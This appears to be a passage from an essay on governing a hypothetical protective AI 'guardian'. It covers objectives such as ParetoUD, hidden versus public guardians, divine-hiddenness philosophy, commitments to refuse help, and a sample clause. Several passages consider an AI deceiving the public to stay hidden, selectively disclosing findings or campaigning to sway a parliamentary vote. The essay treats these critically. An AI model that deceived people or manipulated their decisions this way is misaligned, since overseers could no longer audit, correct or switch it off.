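EU_θ(π) is the expected total score for policy π, judged throughout by a person in state θ, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The AI may influence someone only if no version of her would rather it had done nothing, which means EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every θ. The ParetoUD objective picks a policy that passes this test, chosen so that any other passing policy that is better for one version of her is worse for another.

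In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can persuade Taylor to take up either career. Taylor would prefer whichever career they took up, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the AI may persuade Taylor either way. ParetoUD doesn't determine which career the AI should choose, and a guardian with a similar choice could pick the option that serves its own interests.

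Such agreement is rare. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI could motivate him, but once he became a poet he would dislike the life and prefer that the AI had done nothing, so the AI must leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives on five examples, and in three of them ParetoUD selected only inaction. In a fourth, the website that shows news or clickbait, it selected news, which they treat as inaction. They concede that the test may be too restrictive, and suggest that if no action can pass it, people should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

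The guardian's statement about measles could easily fail. Suppose three versions of one member would score the guardian's conduct like this:

| Version of the member | Guardian keeps silent | Guardian publishes the statement |
|---|---|---|
| As she is now | 5 | 6 |
| After learning that it ignores measles | 3 | 8 |
| After a campaign convinces her that all health spending is waste | 5 | 4 |

The third version vetoes the statement, even if she would exist only after a campaign that the guardian will never run. A more persuasive guardian could produce more versions of her, so it would face more possible vetoes. An auditor could exclude the versions that only manipulation would produce, but would then need a separate account of manipulation.

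Silence passes automatically because the baseline is the policy of doing nothing. If the baseline were instead a world that never had a guardian, one version of one member who valued self-reliance above safety could veto the guardian's existence. The possibility of such an objection is a good reason to consult these people before building the guardian, but giving each of them a veto is probably too strict a rule for a whole country.

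### Separate baselines for separate decisions

The baselines conflict much less if we use each one to judge a different decision. The default policy suits the guardian's individual acts, since the guardian can always follow it. The world without a guardian suits the decision to build one, because that world is still a real alternative at that point. Reflection suits the choice of remedies.

In the parliament's case, the silent guardian followed its policy and committed no breach. The guardian's builders are answerable for the 50-point drop, which they could have estimated before the launch. The parliament can then look for ways to narrow the gap between 30% and 60%. Stating what the guardian doesn't cover would close half of it. A campaign could close all of it, so the clause has to limit remedies to giving people information or money.

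A weakness of this arrangement is that the builders may be dead or bankrupt after twenty years. The clause could require the country to decide every ten years whether to keep the guardian, so that somebody in office is always answerable. But by then the country will depend on the guardian, and may vote to keep it only because losing it would hurt. The review should therefore also assess how well the country could cope alone and how long it would need to rebuild its defences.

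Nobody would owe anything for the part of the drop that informed members would endorse. That seems right, since those members are sensibly using a service they have.

### Hiding the guardian

Designers might prefer to shrink the presence effects themselves. In Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario, as Conn summarizes it, the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and hides so well that many doubt it exists.

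The name is apt, because philosophers of religion have long discussed why God, if there is one, isn't more obvious. In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant imagined what would happen if people could prove God's existence, so that "God and eternity with their awful majesty would stand unceasingly before our eyes". They would obey the moral law mostly from fear, occasionally from hope and never from duty. Kant thought human conduct would then become like a puppet show, in which the figures gesture well but have no life.

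In the twentieth century, John Hick argued that God keeps people at an "epistemic distance". *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* explains that, on this view, the world is ambiguous and doesn't force God's existence on anyone, so belief takes effort. Michael Murray's version is about coercion. *Divine Hiddenness and Inculpable Ignorance* (Lovering, 2004) quotes his definition, which says that a threat coerces somebody into an act if it creates a desire so strong that she can't reasonably choose anything else. Murray's example is a mugger holding a gun to his back. He thinks that if God were evident, the prospect of eternal punishment would have the same effect on at least many people, who could then no longer form their own characters by choosing between good and evil.

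The usual reply, from the philosopher J. L. Schellenberg, is that firm believers often sin. In *Of Providence and Puppet Shows*, Paytas (2019) cites Schellenberg's example of the apostle Paul, who hardly doubted God's existence and still struggled with temptation. Richard Swinburne, who defends the coercion argument, conceded that such believers can commit minor sins but not the gravest ones. Paytas thinks this concession badly weakens the argument.

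*Kant on the Wise Adaptation of Our Cognitive Faculties* reports another objection to Kant, from Eric Watkins, who points out that Kant himself seems to believe people can always act from duty, whatever else they want. If so, they could still act from duty even if God's existence were evident.

Paytas answers by reading Kant differently. On this reading, people could still do wrong in full view of God, but they could never see doing right as a real sacrifice. Duty and self-interest would always seem to agree, so people could not learn to act from duty. Kant describes a man who must either slander an innocent person or go to the gallows. The man can't be sure what he would do, but he must admit that he *could* refuse, and so he discovers that he is free. If he knew that God would reward him, refusing would also be the prudent choice, and he would have no conflict to learn from.

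Lovering objects that hiddenness has moral costs too. Some people who see no sign of God conclude, through no fault of their own, that nothing is right or wrong. Hiddenness was supposed to protect people's chance to form a moral character, but these people lose that chance because they can't intend to do good or evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hiddenness of God* also reports a broader reply that people could gain the same benefits within a developing relationship with God.

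Murray's argument gives little reason to hide a guardian from the parliament. The guardian doesn't punish lying or reward kindness, and it will protect the country however members vote on the programme. It might coerce the laboratory director who wants to study a dangerous virus, but stopping dangerous projects is part of its job. Paytas's argument applies better to the vote. Members who can count on rescue never have to give up anything important for their country's safety, and may lose the habit of taking responsibility for it.

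Hiding the guardian would reduce the presence effects, because nobody would wait for its warnings, count on its help or feel watched by it. The chance of renewal would be 70%, as it is when members attribute the quiet years to luck, so only 10 of the 50 points would remain.

But with full information the chance would be 60%. Some members would therefore be paying for a programme because somebody had arranged for them to make a mistake.

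Keeping the secret would also require deception. Doctors would want to know why a plague had suddenly died out, so the guardian or its operators would have to invent an explanation or let a wrong one stand. Hospitals might then adopt a useless drug that had been credited with ending the plague. If each rescue had a 5% chance of exposing the guardian, it would have only a 36% chance of staying hidden through 20 rescues (0.95²⁰). After exposure, people could suspect it of causing any lucky event, and the presence effects would return, perhaps stronger.

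Worst of all, nobody can audit, correct or switch off a machine they don't know about. Its operators would be training an AI to deceive the public for decades while trusting it not to deceive them. Moving a vote closer to where it would have been seems far too small a benefit to justify this.

A milder option is for the guardian to be public knowledge without being constantly in view. *God's Hiddenness and the Possibility of Moral Action* draws a similar distinction. It finds it plausible that a close and lasting relationship with God would reduce people's moral autonomy, but much less plausible that somewhat more evidence than they have now would harm them. The guardian could publish its rules and records but never televise its rescues. People would probably think about it less and feel less watched, though anyone drawing up a health budget would still take it into account.

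### Promising to help only with some things

The guardian could publish a narrow policy instead of hiding, and bind itself to refuse everything else. Publishing the policy would correct false conclusions drawn from its silence, such as the members' mistake about measles, and raise the chance of renewal from 30% to 45%. The laboratory director would also learn which studies the guardian would actually stop. People would still reasonably rely on the guardian, and any effect of being observed would remain.

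Refusing help meets the Samaritan's dilemma again. In the earlier game, keeping the surveillance programme has an expected cost of 4 to everyone. Dropping it costs 5 if the guardian helps in an outbreak and 10 if nobody does. Without a commitment, every country drops its programme and the cost is 5. Suppose the guardian really is bound to refuse, and a share k of countries respond by keeping their programmes. The average cost per country is then:

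4k + 10(1 − k) = 10 − 6k

This is less than 5 only if k is above 5/6. If more than one country in six drops its programme anyway, because it is poor, is badly governed or doesn't believe the promise, the refusals do more harm than the improved incentives do good.

As in the earlier game, countries would also have little reason to believe the promise. Designers could make it credible by designing the guardian not to care about local outbreaks, but many people would reasonably fear an AI that could watch a city suffer and be indifferent.

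Charging for rescues works better in this game. If the country had to repay the 15 that its rescue costs the rest of the world, dropping the programme would cost it 0.2 × (10 + 15) = 5, so it would keep the programme, which costs 4. A country that dropped it by mistake would still get help. The dilemma would then arise over repayment, since other governments may be unwilling to collect from a poor country that has just had an epidemic. But forgiving the debt would be a much smaller failure than either breaking or keeping a promise to let people die.

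### Withholding help at random

An auditor who wanted real figures could ask the guardian to refuse help at random in some cases and compare the outcomes with those where it helped. This wouldn't work for pandemics, because an infection in a country refused help would spread to the others. The random refusals would have to be limited to smaller problems, such as local outbreaks.

Even there, refusing help could lead to many deaths. Suppose the guardian helps with 100 local outbreaks a year, and each would kill 200 more people without it. Refusing help in one outbreak in ten would then lead to 2,000 more deaths a year. A lottery is fair in the sense that every country has the same chance beforehand, but the relatives of those 2,000 people would know that the guardian could have saved them. Asking countries to volunteer would be fairer, but the volunteers would probably be countries with strong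 defences, and we would learn the least about reliance from them.

This lottery would also measure the wrong thing. It compares outbreaks in which the guardian helped with outbreaks in which it did not, but all the countries had the same expectation of help when they set their budgets. The comparison can therefore measure what help does once an outbreak begins, but not how expecting help affects a vote.

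A small lottery wouldn't reduce reliance much either. In the earlier game, a country drops its programme if it thinks the chance of help is above 75%. Refusing one time in ten leaves that chance at 90%, so countries would still drop their programmes. Refusing three times in ten would lower it to 70% and change their decision, but three times as many people would die if some countries guessed wrong.

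To measure the effect of expectations, the guardian would have to announce years in advance which countries it will not help with local outbreaks. Suppose 45% of those countries then renew their programmes, compared with 30% of the others. For that difference to be as large as two standard errors, each group would need about 82 countries:

n = (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.075² ≈ 82

That is most of the countries in the world, and the result would still measure only the effect of the extra help, because everyone in both groups would still expect the guardian to stop pandemics.

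Randomizing what the guardian publishes would be safer. It could send its statement about measles to half of the world's regional parliaments this year and to the other half next year. Nobody would lose any protection, and the delay would be short. News travels between regions, so the comparison would probably understate the statement's effect, but it would still show whether explaining the guardian's coverage corrects people's mistakes.

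### A sample clause

The wording below divides the work between the baselines and relies on openness to reduce mistakes.

> 1. The guardian must follow its Published Policy, which lists the dangers the guardian acts on, how reliably it can stop each one, and the dangers it leaves to others.
>
> 2. As part of the Policy, the guardian must publish every finding that changes this list, in full, within a month and without a recommendation.
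>
> 3. Outside its protective task, the guardian must not shift the chance of any public decision by more than ten percentage points from what it would be if the guardian followed the Policy. Shifts in the same decision add up.
>
> 4. The protective task is to stop specific catastrophes that are under way or in preparation. It never includes influencing a vote.
>
> 5. The guardian must not deceive or threaten anyone to influence a public decision, however small the effect.
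>
> 6. The parliament adopts the Policy for at most ten years at a time, after independent experts have estimated how its decisions would go without a guardian. The parliament is accountable for the Policy's effects. It may correct them by requiring more information or by spending money, but not by ordering the guardian to campaign.

The third paragraph sets a default-policy baseline, and the first two prevent that default from being silence when people need to know something. The sixth reserves the baseline of a world without a guardian for the decision whether to have one. If a guardian protects many countries, each parliament could adopt the rules on what the guardian publishes in its country, but the parliaments would have to agree on a single list of dangers.

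Here is a case that puts the clause under strain. Two months before the vote, the guardian discovers that it has been relying on the programme's clinics to notice new infections. If the programme ended, its chance of stopping a pandemic would fall from 99% to 95%. It also discovers that most of the clinics' alarms are false and that checking them slows it down, which the 99% already takes into account. The guardian now has an excellent protective reason to want renewal. Suppose its options have these effects:

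| What the guardian does | Chance of renewal | Shift from the Policy baseline, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the whole finding | 58% | 0 |
| Publishes nothing new | 45% | −13 |
| Publishes the fall to 95% but not the false alarms | 70% | +12 |
| Campaigns for the programme | 85% | +27 |

The clause requires the first option and forbids the rest. If the default had been plain silence, the guardian would have had to keep the finding to itself.

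The ten-point limit adds little to the rule, though. With 101 members voting independently, the chance of renewal rises from 58% to 70% if each member's probability of supporting it rises by only about 1.6 points. An auditor who showed the whole finding to one panel of citizens and the selective version to another would need nearly 8,000 people in each to detect that difference reliably. Comparing the published finding with the guardian's own records would be far easier, and is enough to prove a breach of the second paragraph. The limit is mainly useful against large shifts by methods that nobody thought to write a rule about.

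The clause also has a loophole, because a guardian that never checks how much it relies on the clinics has no finding to publish. The Policy would need a timetable of questions that the guardian must investigate, and somebody other than the guardian should write it.

The members may also read the whole finding and still drop the programme. If a pandemic threatens in 3% of years and would kill 10 million people, the fall from 99% to 95% means 12,000 more expected deaths a year (0.03 × 0.04 × 10,000,000). The clause requires the guardian to accept this. Some people will think that no vote is worth so many lives. They could ask the parliament to make early detection part of the protective task, so that the guardian runs clinics of its own. Dropping the programme would then be safer, and more members would probably do it.
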